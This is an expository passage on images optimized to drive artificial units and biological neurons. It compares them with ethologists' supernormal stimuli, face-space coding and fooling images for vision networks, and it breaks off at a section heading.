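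### Staying close to photographs

Researchers have recently tried to make optimized images more like natural ones instead of making the response as strong as possible. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) say in *VITAL* that existing methods often produce unrecognizable images with repeated patterns. Their method aligns the optimized image with the distribution of features in real images.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the search for a single best picture with a description of many pictures. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting picture x among natural images. They look for a new distribution, q(x), that reaches a chosen average activation while staying as close as possible to p. The solution is

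q(x) = p(x) e^(βa(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is 0, this is just the natural distribution. As β rises, pictures that excite the unit become more common, and a very large β gives results like those of activation maximization.

Suppose a unit is linear, with weights w, and natural images form a bell-shaped cloud around an average picture. Ordinary gradient ascent moves an image in the direction w. Raising β instead moves the whole cloud in the direction Σw, where Σ measures how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together, so Σw is a smoothed version of w. Fine speckle may excite the unit, but it is so rare in photographs that raising β adds little of it.

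Zhou and colleagues also criticize looking only at the photographs that excite a unit most. If we keep every photograph above some threshold, most will be only just above it. With an exponential tail, 63% would be within one σ of the threshold. A small change in the threshold can then replace many of the examples and make the unit seem to respond to something else. In a simple two-dimensional test, their own method stayed closer to the original distribution than a strict threshold with the same average activation, at a distance of 0.51 compared with 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

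They then applied the method to DINOv3, a recent vision network. To stand in for p(x), they used a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. This brings back the difficulty with generators. Nobody can write down the true distribution of natural images, so what counts as natural depends on what the diffusion model learned from its training photographs.

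## Images optimized for neurons in the visual cortex

An artificial unit gives the same response every time it receives the same picture, and researchers can test it with as many pictures as they like. In a living monkey, a neuron's response to a picture varies from one showing to the next and may weaken with repetition, and the experiment ends when the animal no longer wants to look at the screen.

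Researchers can find optimized images despite these limits in two ways. They can use the neuron's own responses to guide the search, as Ponce and colleagues did with their genetic algorithm. Or they can record the neuron's responses to ordinary pictures, train a network to predict them, and run activation maximization on the network. They then show the resulting image to the animal to test whether the neuron responds as predicted.

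Both methods can make an image seem better than it is, the first because of noise. Suppose that a neuron responds to each of 40 pictures with an average of 50 spikes per second, or 6.5 spikes in a window of 130 milliseconds. If the spikes arrive at random, a single count will typically be off by about 2.5 spikes, or 20 spikes per second. The picture with the highest count will then seem to evoke about 90 spikes per second, although it is no better than the rest. Researchers can avoid this error by showing that picture again and using only the new responses.

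In the second method, the problem is error in the model. Write m(x) for the predicted response to picture x, a(x) for the neuron's true average response, and e(x) for the model's error:

m(x) = a(x) + e(x)

Searching for the image x with the highest predicted response m(x) favours images that excite the neuron, but also images whose effect the model overestimates. The prediction for an optimized image therefore tends to be too high, even if the model's errors average out to zero over ordinary images. Measuring the neuron's real response corrects for this, but some of the best-known recent results lack that measurement.

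### Searching with a neuron's own responses

The generator that Ponce and colleagues used makes 256-by-256-pixel colour pictures. It was trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs but isn't limited to pictures like those. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that codes outside the training set may produce arbitrary patterns that don't resemble any object.

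Each search began with 40 random grey textures. The pictures appeared one by one, each for a tenth of a second, and a search took between one and three hours. The researchers mixed in ordinary reference pictures for comparison and to check whether the neuron's responses were weakening.

At first, the neuron whose optimized images showed a brown and pink shape fired more to the reference pictures than to the synthetic ones. Over the search, its firing rose by about 52 spikes per second for synthetic pictures and fell by about 16 for reference pictures. Two days later, the researchers tested it again with the best picture from each of the 210 generations and with the 2,550 natural images, showing each picture 10 to 12 times. Pictures from later generations drew more firing than those from earlier ones. The optimized images also drew more firing than the natural images in this second test, so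 spike counts that were high by chance during the search can't explain the difference. If anything, chance favoured the natural images, because there were more of them.

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 such searches in six monkeys, at recording sites in the inferotemporal cortex, where each electrode picked up one neuron or a few neighbouring ones. Responses to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of the searches, while responses to the reference pictures changed significantly in only 15. The average increase in response to the synthetic images ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across the monkeys.

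The researchers also compared the strongest response to any synthetic image with the strongest response to any natural one, since a rise in firing during a search doesn't show that the synthetic images excite a site more than natural ones do. The two responses differed significantly in 25 of the 46 searches, and the response to the synthetic image was stronger in 24 of those. The method nearly always finds images that excite a site more than random textures do, but its images clearly outperformed the natural ones in only about half of the searches. Some of these comparisons used only 108 natural images, which made it easier for a synthetic image to produce the strongest response.

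Ponce and colleagues describe one site that fired slightly more to natural images than to optimized ones, by four spikes per second, or 3.7% of the site's maximum rate. It fired most to photographs of a caretaker who visited the monkeys every day in a protective mask and gown. The optimized images for this site somewhat resembled the caretaker. If the researchers had not included photographs of someone the monkeys knew, the optimized images might have appeared to drive this site more strongly than natural ones.

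### Different images from the same neuron

Repeated searches with the same neuron produced similar but not identical images. For example, the details of the brown and pink shape differed between three searches on different days. Ponce and colleagues suggest that the images differed because the neuron may respond equally well to several versions of the pattern, its responses vary, and the algorithm takes a partly random path. Noise in the neuron's responses is probably not the whole explanation, because Xiao and Kreiman also got different images from repeated searches on artificial units, which have no noise.

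If an optimized image shows what a neuron responds to, natural pictures that resemble it should also excite the neuron. To measure resemblance, Ponce and colleagues compared the activity that pictures caused in a late layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. From a collection of at least 60,000 pictures, they chose the ten closest to the optimized image, ten from the middle of the range and the ten least like it, then recorded how the same neurons responded to them. The neurons fired more to the closest pictures than to the others, and most to the optimized images. Resemblance to the optimized image therefore partly predicts how a neuron responds to ordinary pictures, even though the optimized image lies outside their range.

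Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex usually keep the same preferences among pictures when the pictures move, shrink or rotate. Ponce and colleagues tested in two monkeys whether this invariance also holds for optimized images. They showed three synthetic and three natural images at three positions, three sizes and four angles, and measured how much each neuron's ranking of the images changed. The ranking of the synthetic images changed more than that of the natural ones, and they concluded that neurons are less invariant for more effective stimuli.

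Noise may be a simpler explanation. The three natural images came from the closest, middle and furthest matches to an optimized image, so the neuron should respond to them very differently. The three synthetic images all came from the last generation of a search and were probably about equally effective, so noise could easily change their ranking. Neurons may well be more sensitive to the position and size of an optimized image, but this test can't separate that from noise.

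Ponce and colleagues also checked the method in V1, where much simpler tests can reveal what a neuron responds to. They ran six searches there and compared the angles of the edges in the resulting images with the angles that each site preferred in tests with striped patterns. The two matched fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the data. They also guided searches by the average firing across an array of up to 32 sites. These searches raised the firing of 61% of the individual sites in one monkey, 93% in another and 99.5% in a third.

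The choice of generator limits what a search can find. Wang and Ponce compared the original generator, which makes texture-like pictures, with BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of whole objects. They ran 154 pairs of searches, with each pair testing both generators at the same site, and counted a search as successful if firing rose significantly above its starting level.

| Area | Successful searches, texture-like pictures | Successful searches, pictures of objects |
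|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Back part of the inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In V1 and V4, the texture-like pictures also produced more firing by the end. In the inferotemporal cortex, the final firing rates did not differ significantly. One site there responded about equally to the first generator's brown curved surface and the second generator's bird-like creature on grass, whose neck had a similar curved edge. So in this area, realistic pictures of objects can excite a neuron about as much as texture-like ones. These experiments defined success only as an improvement on the starting level, so they don't show whether either kind of picture produces more firing than the best photograph.

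### Optimizing on a model of V4

In May 2019, the same month as Ponce and colleagues' paper in *Cell*, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo of MIT published a test of the second method in *Science*. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they showed the same images to monkeys and to a network trained on more than a million labelled pictures. By comparing the responses, they matched V4 neurons to elements of the network, 5 to 40 neurons at a time. They then used the network to make images predicted to produce a high response in one chosen neuron. They called this "stretching" because they aimed to push the neuron beyond its usual range.

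Three macaques saw the images. At 40 of the 59 sites tested, the synthetic images produced more firing than any picture of a real-world object, according to Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys’ brain cells*. The firing was typically 39% above the site's maximum for real-world pictures. The synthetic images also produced more firing than patterns that other researchers had designed by hand for neurons in this pathway. MIT News gives a similar figure, about 40%, but words the comparison more loosely, as if it were with natural images in general. The difference matters because a response 40% above the average for natural images would be unremarkable.

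The natural images were partly artificial. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes what is evidently the same set of recordings, made with 640 grey pictures that each showed a computer-drawn object at a random size and angle in front of an unrelated photograph. The 64 objects included animals, faces, boats and chairs. V4 neurons respond to colour as well as shape, so a larger set with colour photographs might have raised the natural maximum considerably. If responses have the exponential tail described earlier, the best of about 10,000 such pictures would match a 39% lead over the best of 640. Noise is less of a concern because the monkeys saw each picture 31 to 51 times.

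Bashivan and colleagues then tried a harder task, exciting the neurons at one site while keeping others nearby as quiet as possible. Science News reports that the synthetic images did this significantly better than real-world pictures at 25 of 33 sites. This is also useful evidence about the stretching result, because an image that worked simply by having stronger contrast would probably excite the neighbouring neurons too. Since the researchers could often raise one site's activity separately, their images must contain features that excite some V4 neurons more than others.

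The models could find images that raised a neuron's firing, but they were much worse at predicting by how much. According to MIT News, their predictions were nearly 90% accurate for natural images but only about 54% accurate for synthetic ones. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review, describes measured responses in such experiments as matching the predicted firing rate, which overstates these models' accuracy.

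Ponce and colleagues found that images from their direct searches could drive neurons more strongly than images optimized on network models. Errors in the models may explain the difference. However, a model lets researchers test thousands of alternatives overnight without the animal, which a direct search requires.

### Better than stripes in mouse V1

Walker, Sinz and their colleagues used the second method on mice in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). They chose V1 so they could test the standard account, in which a V1 neuron responds most to a Gabor pattern, a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges.

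On the first day, each of five mice saw 5,000 greyscale photographs once and another 100 photographs ten times. A microscope recorded the activity of over 2,000 neurons in each mouse through a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron fires. This measures firing less directly than counting spikes does. Overnight, the researchers trained a network to predict the responses, taking into account the mouse's eye movements, pupil size and running. Its predictions were about 78% as good as possible given the noise in the recordings.

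They then used gradient ascent to make an optimized image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. To reduce speckle that might suit only one network, they averaged the gradient over four copies trained from different random starting weights. They gave all the images the same average brightness and contrast, then showed them to the same neurons over the following days.

For comparison, they trained a linear version of the network. A linear unit's best image is a scaled copy of its weights, so if these neurons were linear, the two images for each neuron would be the same. They also used the full network to find each neuron's best Gabor pattern and its best patch from 5,000 new photographs. The patches had the same size, position and contrast as the optimized image. All the responses in this table are measured ones:

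| Compared with | Neurons | Optimized image stronger | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best patch of a photograph | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The whole of that photograph | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The comparison with Gabor patterns is the strongest evidence against the standard account. Many mouse V1 neurons respond more to images with corners, checkerboards or curved strokes than to the best Gabor patterns the researchers could find. The comparison with the linear model is somewhat weaker evidence, because Walker and Sinz started with neurons that both the linear model and the full network predicted reasonably well, then favoured those for which the network had the largest advantage. These were the neurons that the linear model's images were most likely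 to drive poorly.

Photographs did better, and the optimized image excited only about a third of the neurons significantly more than the best patch did. If there were no real differences, noise should make about 4 of the 150 patches look significantly better than the optimized image, but 11 did, so a few neurons probably do respond more to photographs. The network picked each patch based on predicted responses, so another of the 5,000 might have excited the real neuron more.

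Walker and Sinz also estimated how rarely photographs excite the neurons strongly. On average, only 1.6% of the patches had a predicted activation above half that of the optimized image, and only 0.04%, or two in 5,000, were above three quarters. Yet the patches with the highest predicted activation looked strikingly like the optimized images, so the features that excite these neurons seem to be common in ordinary scenes. The optimized images are therefore quite unlike the striped rod that excites gull chicks.

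Searches from different random starting images ended at nearly the same picture. Walker and Sinz took this as a sign that the selected neurons had few obvious invariances. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* complicates this conclusion by describing images synthesized to differ from a neuron's optimized image while still exciting the neuron. As a control, the researchers made random changes to the optimized image that were smaller, in pixel terms, than the differences in the synthesized images. In live mice, the randomly changed images drew only 55% as much activity as the synthesized ones. A neuron can thus respond much less after a small change to its optimized image than after a larger change of another kind.

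### Searching for the weakest response

Models can also be used to find images that suppress a neuron. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, published in *eLife* in 2026, describes models of 453 macaque neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, trained on the neurons' responses to thousands of natural images. The researchers kept only the neurons whose responses the models predicted reasonably well, 443 in V1 and 205 in V4. For each one, they used gradient ascent to find the image with the highest predicted response, then reversed the search to find the image with the lowest. They also ranked 1.2 million photographs by predicted response.

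Some neurons respond strongly to a few photographs and hardly at all to the rest. Their weakest responses are all close to their resting rate, so there is little to learn from them. But 315 of the V1 neurons and 168 of the V4 neurons responded in a more graded way. They tended to fire steadily even when the monkey saw only a grey screen, so their firing could fall as well as rise.

The images that excited the graded neurons least were as organized as those that excited them most. One combination of contours and colours might raise a V4 neuron's predicted firing while another lowered it, which the researchers call dual-feature selectivity. They found similar patterns when they ranked photographs by the predicted responses of neurons in mouse V1 and two neighbouring areas.

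Much of this evidence consists of predictions, because the monkeys did not see the optimized images. The researchers checked the models in two other ways. First, they used photographs that the monkeys had seen but that were not used in training. In the graded neurons, the photograph with the lowest predicted response generally drew firing below the resting rate, which is direct evidence that certain photographs suppress these neurons. Second, they trained separate models on the same recordings, and these also predicted extremely high or low responses to the optimized images. This shows that the predictions don't depend on one particular network, but it doesn't replace showing the images to a monkey.

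These neurons are a little like Ghirlanda and Enquist's index of responding, which adds the overlap with one stimulus and subtracts the overlap with another. For graded V4 neurons, similarity to the most and least exciting photographs together explained about 23% of the variation in predicted responses, compared with about 4% for similarity to random photographs. The match is far from complete, and nobody trained the monkeys to reject the suppressive features. But if a neuron works this way, an optimized image can increase its response both by strengthening features that excite it and by leaving out those that suppress it. Photographs often contain both kinds of feature, which may be one reason synthetic images can excite these neurons more.

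### Optimized images for human brain regions

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so they use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. fMRI divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. An image optimized for a region raises its average response, but it may not be the best image for any single neuron there.

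Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used the activity of an image-recognition network to predict people's fMRI responses to film clips. They used gradient ascent to make images that maximized the predicted response of each of five visual regions, including regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. When two people saw the images in a scanner, four of the five regions in each person responded most to the images made for that region. The difference was significant in three regions for one person and in one for the other. Images based on the average predictions for four people also had the intended effect in four new people, and the effect was significant in three of the five regions.

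These measured responses show that the images excite their target regions. But Shinkle and Lescroart compared the images with ones made for other regions, not with photographs, so their experiment doesn't test whether the responses exceed the natural maximum. A face-like image could excite the face region more than a scene-like image does, but no more than a photograph of a face does.

Bladon and Bent did compare an optimized image with a photograph, but only in a model. TRIBE v2 bases its predictions on the internal activity of a network trained on video. They optimized still images for seven regions, running 3,000 steps of gradient ascent from each of five starting points. Their objective rewarded a high predicted response in the target region and penalized a high average response in the rest of the cortex. The predicted responses of the face region were:

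| Picture | Predicted response |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

The fourfold advantage over the photograph depends on the scale's zero point, which is the region's average level of activity rather than no activity. If we measure from the score for random noise instead, the ratio falls to 3.6. The difference between the scores, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation of the fMRI signal, is easier to interpret.

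Bladon and Bent intended the comparison only as a rough guide to size. The model's predictions should be treated with caution, because the image they optimized for V3, an area between V2 and V4, had a higher predicted response in V4 (0.251) than in V3 (0.179). The larger problem is that the search may have found images that score well because of errors in TRIBE v2, not images that would excite a real brain. The V4 models in the monkey experiments were much less accurate for synthetic images than for natural ones, and no one has measured how accurate TRIBE v2 is for synthetic images.

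In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) report both predictions and a measured comparison with the best natural images. Their method searches the internal codes of a network that links pictures and language, then uses a diffusion model to turn the best code into a realistic picture. They tested the results for six visual regions on a second model not used in the search. For most participants and regions, this second model predicted a stronger response to the optimized images than to the best natural ones. This makes it less likely that the search merely exploited the first model's errors, although both models were trained on the same brain recordings and could share some errors.

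To test measured responses, Chen and colleagues chose the amygdala, a region deep in the brain that is important in emotion. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* had already described images synthesized to raise the response predicted by models of the amygdala. Chen and colleagues took 65 photographs with a predicted response near zero and altered them to raise that response. Most of the resulting images showed faces with strong expressions. They also picked the 65 photographs with the highest predicted responses from a set of 72,000. Six new participants saw every picture twice in the scanner.

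The optimized images drew a stronger amygdala response than the photographs they started from, but not a stronger one than the best photographs (p = 0.87). This may be partly due to how Chen and colleagues chose the images. To keep the pictures varied, they stopped each search once it reached 95% of the largest predicted change. They also used models averaged over eight other people, and suggest that models fitted to each participant might do better. The amygdala isn't mainly a visual region, so this result doesn't rule out a gain in the regions where the second model predicted one.

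In the scans, V4 and some neighbouring visual areas responded more to the optimized images than to the matching photographs, whether the images were meant to raise or lower the amygdala's response. Chen and colleagues had not optimized the images for V4, and they suggest that the bright colours and textures may be responsible.

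## Exaggerated features and unfamiliar patterns

A stimulus can draw a stronger response than the natural one by exaggerating a feature of natural stimuli, as a caricature does, or by containing a pattern that no natural stimulus has. The optimized images seem to include both kinds. Those for mouse V1 neurons looked like patches of ordinary photographs, while the brown and pink shape that excited the monkey neuron depicted nothing in particular.

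We could describe almost anything as an exaggeration of something else, so we define the term by how natural stimuli vary. An exaggeration goes further in a direction along which natural stimuli already differ, while an unfamiliar pattern goes in a direction along which they hardly differ. A very dark paper model of a female grayling is an exaggeration because some real females are darker than others. A rod with white stripes is an unfamiliar pattern because no gull has white stripes on its bill.

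Supernormal stimuli include both exaggerated features and unfamiliar patterns. The dark grayling and the extra-light gull's egg are exaggerations. The white stripes on the rod are an unfamiliar pattern if chicks take the rod for a parent's bill, but perhaps an exaggeration if they take it for a segmented worm. Scientific American also reports that guppies in the laboratory prefer potential mates painted blue, although wild guppies aren't blue.

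Dietrich Magnus attracted male fritillary butterflies with a rotating cylinder that flickered faster than a female's wings. The cylinder looks nothing like a butterfly to a person, but if the male's approach depends mainly on flicker, then for that response it is an exaggerated female. Whether a supernormal stimulus resembles the original therefore depends on the features that the animal or neuron responds to, and for a neuron we usually don't know what those are.

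### Caricatures and face cells

Face-selective neurons are the best place to look for exaggeration, because researchers have a good way of describing how faces vary. To draw a caricature of Richard Nixon, according to Scientific American, a cartoonist subtracts the average male face from Nixon's and amplifies the differences. If f is a list of measurements of his face and m is the same list for the average face, then

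caricature = m + k(f − m)

where k is greater than 1. This is the same straight line as in the overlap model of peak shift, with the average face in place of the unrewarded stimulus.

In what psychologists call "face space", the average face is at the centre, and every other face is a point at some distance and direction from it. Giese and Leopold (2005) tested two models of how neurons might encode this space against recordings from monkeys. The model in which a neuron's firing reflects how a face deviates from the average matched the recordings better. *Norm-based face encoding by single neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex* (Leopold, Bondar and Giese, 2006) developed this account. Ponce and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that neurons often respond better to distorted versions of a stimulus than to the original.

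*A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe* (Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone, 2009) tested individual features using cartoon faces with 19 adjustable features, such as the distance between the eyes. Each feature ran from one extreme at −5 to the other at +5, with the average at 0 (*Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing*). Most tuning was ramp-shaped, so firing rose steadily from one end of a feature's range towards the other instead of peaking at a typical value. However, cells responded well to the features only as part of a face, so a cell tuned to eye size did not respond well to eyes on their own.

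In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao extended this approach to realistic faces. The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces* describes their face space of 50 dimensions, half for appearance, such as skin texture, and half for shape, such as the width of the face. They generated 2,000 faces from it and concluded that each neuron measures a face's position along its own axis:

r = c·f

Here r is the neuron's response relative to its response to the average face, f is the face's position relative to the average, and c is the neuron's preferred axis. This is again the formula for a linear unit.

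Suppose a face space has only two dimensions, eye spacing and face width, and a neuron's axis is (2, 1). A face at (1, 1) gives a response of 3, and its caricature at (2, 2) gives 6. But a face at (−1, 1) gives −1, and its caricature gives −2. So caricaturing a face raises the firing of neurons that respond to it more than to the average face, and lowers the firing of those that respond less. Under this model, Ramachandran and Hirstein's proposed experiment, showing a caricature to a cell that responds to one particular face, should therefore work. The caricature still wouldn't be the cell's best stimulus. At the same distance from the average as (1, 1), the best face is at about (1.26, 0.63), directly along the axis, and it gives 3.16.

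There is good evidence that such a code carries a lot of information. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* notes that a few hundred neurons are enough to reconstruct realistic faces in detail. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, object to the claim that Chang and Tsao had "cracked the code" for recognizing faces. They point out that researchers had long proposed that many neurons identify a face together, and they call the rival idea of one neuron per face a straw man. They are questioning how new and complete the account is, so the ramps could still be real.

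It is less clear what happens far from the average. We can keep exaggerating a face indefinitely, but at some point it stops looking like a face. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* suggests that the brain begins to process extreme caricatures partly as objects. So an exaggeration can become an unfamiliar pattern if it goes far enough.

### Further along the axis

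Ponce and colleagues suggest that their optimized images lie along the axes that neurons are tuned to, but further out than anything a monkey would normally see. If so, even the strangest images would be exaggerations, though of features that people have no names for.

Some of the images fit the idea of exaggerated features well. The image optimized for one site that responded to monkey faces had a tan area with two large black dots side by side and a lighter area below. The image for another had a single black dot on tan, which could be an eye. Other images, such as a small black square or something black with orange beneath it, are harder to call exaggerations.

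Ponce and colleagues also measured how closely the photographs they found using AlexNet matched their optimized images. For one image, a pink shape with two dark circles, nine of the closest photographs in ImageNet showed cats, dogs and monkeys. The activity this image caused in AlexNet had an average correlation of 0.38 with the activity caused by the 100 closest photographs, compared with 0.06 for photographs from the middle of the ranking. Across all the experiments, the median correlation with the closest photographs was 0.36. Correlation ignores the overall strength of activity, so it would have been 1 if an optimized image had only scaled up the activity caused by a photograph. The optimized images therefore differ from their nearest photographs in the pattern of activity they cause as well as its strength. They could still be further along a neuron's axis, because no photograph needs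 to lie exactly on that axis.

A larger problem is that face cells may not have one fixed axis. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed three macaques more than a thousand human faces and 1,392 other objects. They calculated each cell's axis twice, once from its responses to faces and once from its responses to objects. The object axes mostly pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, so the cells fired more for objects that were more face-like. The face axes pointed in many directions and were almost unrelated to the object axes.

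This is because the two axes were aligned between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, but then the face axis changed. The change started at about 100 milliseconds and took less than 20 milliseconds. In 62% of cells in one face-selective area, the axis clearly reversed along the two main dimensions. The cells also began to respond to finer differences between faces. None of these changes happened for objects. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cells first help to detect a face and then to identify it. Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist quoted in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), thinks the switch could instead reflect a change in conscious experience.

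This complicates the idea that optimized images are simply further out. Ponce and colleagues counted spikes over a window that covers both periods. If a picture became face-like enough to trigger the switch, making it more face-like might start to reduce the cell's firing. The search might then favour pictures that are as face-like as possible without triggering the switch, which would explain why many of the images look vaguely like faces. This is a guess, and testing it would require recording how cells respond to optimized images from moment to moment.

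### Images from face neurons that people don't call faces

The main evidence for unfamiliar patterns in the brain comes from Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*. Theirs are the experiments that Bhalla compared with Tinbergen's. To choose the neurons, they calculated an index from the average response to faces, F, and the average response to other objects, N:

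face selectivity = (F − N) / (F + N)

A neuron counted as a face neuron if its index was above 0.5, meaning it responded at least three times as strongly to faces as to other objects. The index can exceed 1 if objects reduce firing below the background rate. The study used 39 images from searches on face neurons and 47 from searches on neurons that responded less to faces than to other objects.

One face neuron fired 26 spikes per second above background for human faces, 18 for monkey faces and 64 for its optimized images. Those images are supernormal for that neuron by the usual definition. Across all the face neurons, however, the optimized images were about as effective as faces. Equally effective images can still be used to test whether the neurons respond to faces as such.

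In the first test of what people saw in the images, participants described each one in a single word. For images from face neurons, they used "face" only about 4% of the time. This low figure isn't decisive, because they used "face" only about 7% of the time even for photographs of faces, preferring "woman", "man" or "girl". The most common word for the face neurons' images was "monkey", at 14%, compared with 3% for images from the other neurons. Since the neurons belonged to monkeys, some of those answers may mean that people did see a face.

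The more direct tests are better evidence. The table compares five kinds of image, including photographs of faces redrawn in the image generator's blurry, unrealistic style. In the mouth test, people clicked on the mouth, and a lower score means their clicks agreed more closely.

| Test | Face photographs | Redrawn faces | Images from face neurons | Images from other neurons | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
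| Said there was a face | 94% | 84% | 19% | 11% | 5% |
| How face-like, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Scatter of clicks on "the mouth" | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

People recognized most of the redrawn faces, so the generator's style can't explain why they saw so few faces in the optimized images. But the face neurons' images were slightly more face-like than the others on all three measures. In another test, people chose from five categories. When "face" was one of them, they picked it for 44% of the face neurons' images and 27% of the other neurons' images. People judged the face neurons' images to be slightly more like photographs of dogs than of faces.

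Face neurons fired more to natural images that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. This held even among images of objects that weren't faces. The optimized images, however, drew strong firing despite low ratings. Bardon and colleagues infer that the neurons respond to visual features that usually go with faces, not to the category itself.

This seems right if responding to a category means responding only to its members. But it doesn't show that the neurons have some purpose other than detecting faces. A smoke alarm responds to particles in the air, including steam, but its purpose is still to detect fires. Bardon and colleagues accept that these neurons may well serve to detect faces, and that a large group of neurons might represent the category even if single neurons don't.

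The switch found by Shi and colleagues may help researchers check whether monkeys see faces in the optimized images. It happened reliably for human and monkey faces, less reliably for dogs' faces, and only weakly for objects in which people see faces, such as electrical outlets. If it also happens when a monkey views an optimized image, the monkey's brain is probably treating the image as a face, even if people wouldn't call it one.

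### Patterns that fool networks

Image-recognition networks provided a more extreme case several years earlier. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) used an evolutionary search to find "fooling images", pictures that networks labelled with high confidence but people couldn't recognize.

The first network tested reads handwritten digits. Within 50 generations, the search found pictures resembling television static that this network classified as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. Static was much less effective on AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was about 22%, although pictures for 45 categories reached at least 99%.

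The search did better with a second method, which used mathematical functions to draw regular patterns. After 5,000 generations, the network's median confidence was 88%, similar to that for real photographs. People who knew a picture's label could often see why the network had assigned it. The picture for "starfish" combined the orange of a starfish with the blue of water, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many pictures also repeated a feature, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the confidence slightly. The extra copies seem to have added to the response, much as extra stripes might for a gull chick.

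Some fooling images exaggerate recognizable features and leave out the rest of the object, while others, like the static, are unfamiliar patterns. Fooling images don't have to be supernormal, because confidence measures how much higher one category scores than the others and can't exceed 100%. A photograph can reach nearly the same confidence.

AlexNet was harder to fool with pictures made to be classified as dogs or cats. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because it had learned many similar breeds, so a picture had to score highly for one breed without also scoring highly for similar ones. Staddon's argument about penalties predicts something similar, since the network had to distinguish each breed from others on every side. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that the network had seen more photographs of dogs and cats.

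"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" describes an attempt to fix the digit network by retraining it with the fooling images as a separate category. The network learned to reject those images, but new searches still found others that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

These results date from 2015, and today's far more capable models might label the same patterns differently. But the underlying weakness has outlasted those early networks. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes stickers that made a vision system read a stop sign as a yield sign, and patterned glasses that made face-recognition software mistake a man for the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. Inputs like these, designed to make a network give a wrong answer, are called adversarial examples. They include ordinary photographs with changes too small to see.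 Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that adversarial examples exist in essentially all neural networks. Training a network on them makes it more resistant, but needs a lot of computing power and reduces its accuracy on ordinary images.

### Many small changes

Invisible changes can have large effects because a picture has so many pixels. Take a linear unit with n inputs and change each one by a small amount ε, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative. Every change then raises the response, by a total of

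ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. Suppose that each input runs from 0 to 1 and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If we change every input by ε = 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale, in the direction that increases the response, the response rises by 7.7. Changing one input from 0 to 1 would alter it by only 0.01. If we made the same tiny changes in random directions, most would cancel out, and the response would typically change by about 0.017.

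The gap between the best change and a random change grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. This table shows how much of the best possible effect a random change of equal size typically has on a linear detector:

| What the experimenter can vary | Dimensions | Random change, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the gull rod | 4 | 50% |
| Features of the cartoon faces | 19 | 23% |
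| Chang and Tsao's face space | 50 | 14% |
| Codes for the image generator | 4,096 | 1.6% |
| Colour values in a 256-by-256 picture | 196,608 | 0.2% |

An experimenter will come close to the best combination of four features by trying a few models. Trying examples at random is hopeless with thousands of dimensions, but a search guided by the responses can still make progress. Natural photographs aren't random directions, so they drive a unit more strongly than the table suggests, but they are unlikely to match its weights in every pixel.

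This helps to explain why ethologists usually found exaggerations. They changed, by hand, a few features that a person could see and name, such as length, colour or stripes. Even the unfamiliar stripes came from a short list that someone had thought of. A search over pixels can combine thousands of changes that have no name and mean nothing individually. If someone could run such a search on a gull chick, the result might look much stranger than a striped rod.

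The argument applies less well to living neurons. Noise would probably hide changes of a single brightness step, and the optimized images for monkeys visibly differ from photographs. The generator also cannot produce most fine patterns. Optimized images for neurons therefore fall between the ethologists' models and the static that fooled the digit network.

### Explanations of adversarial examples

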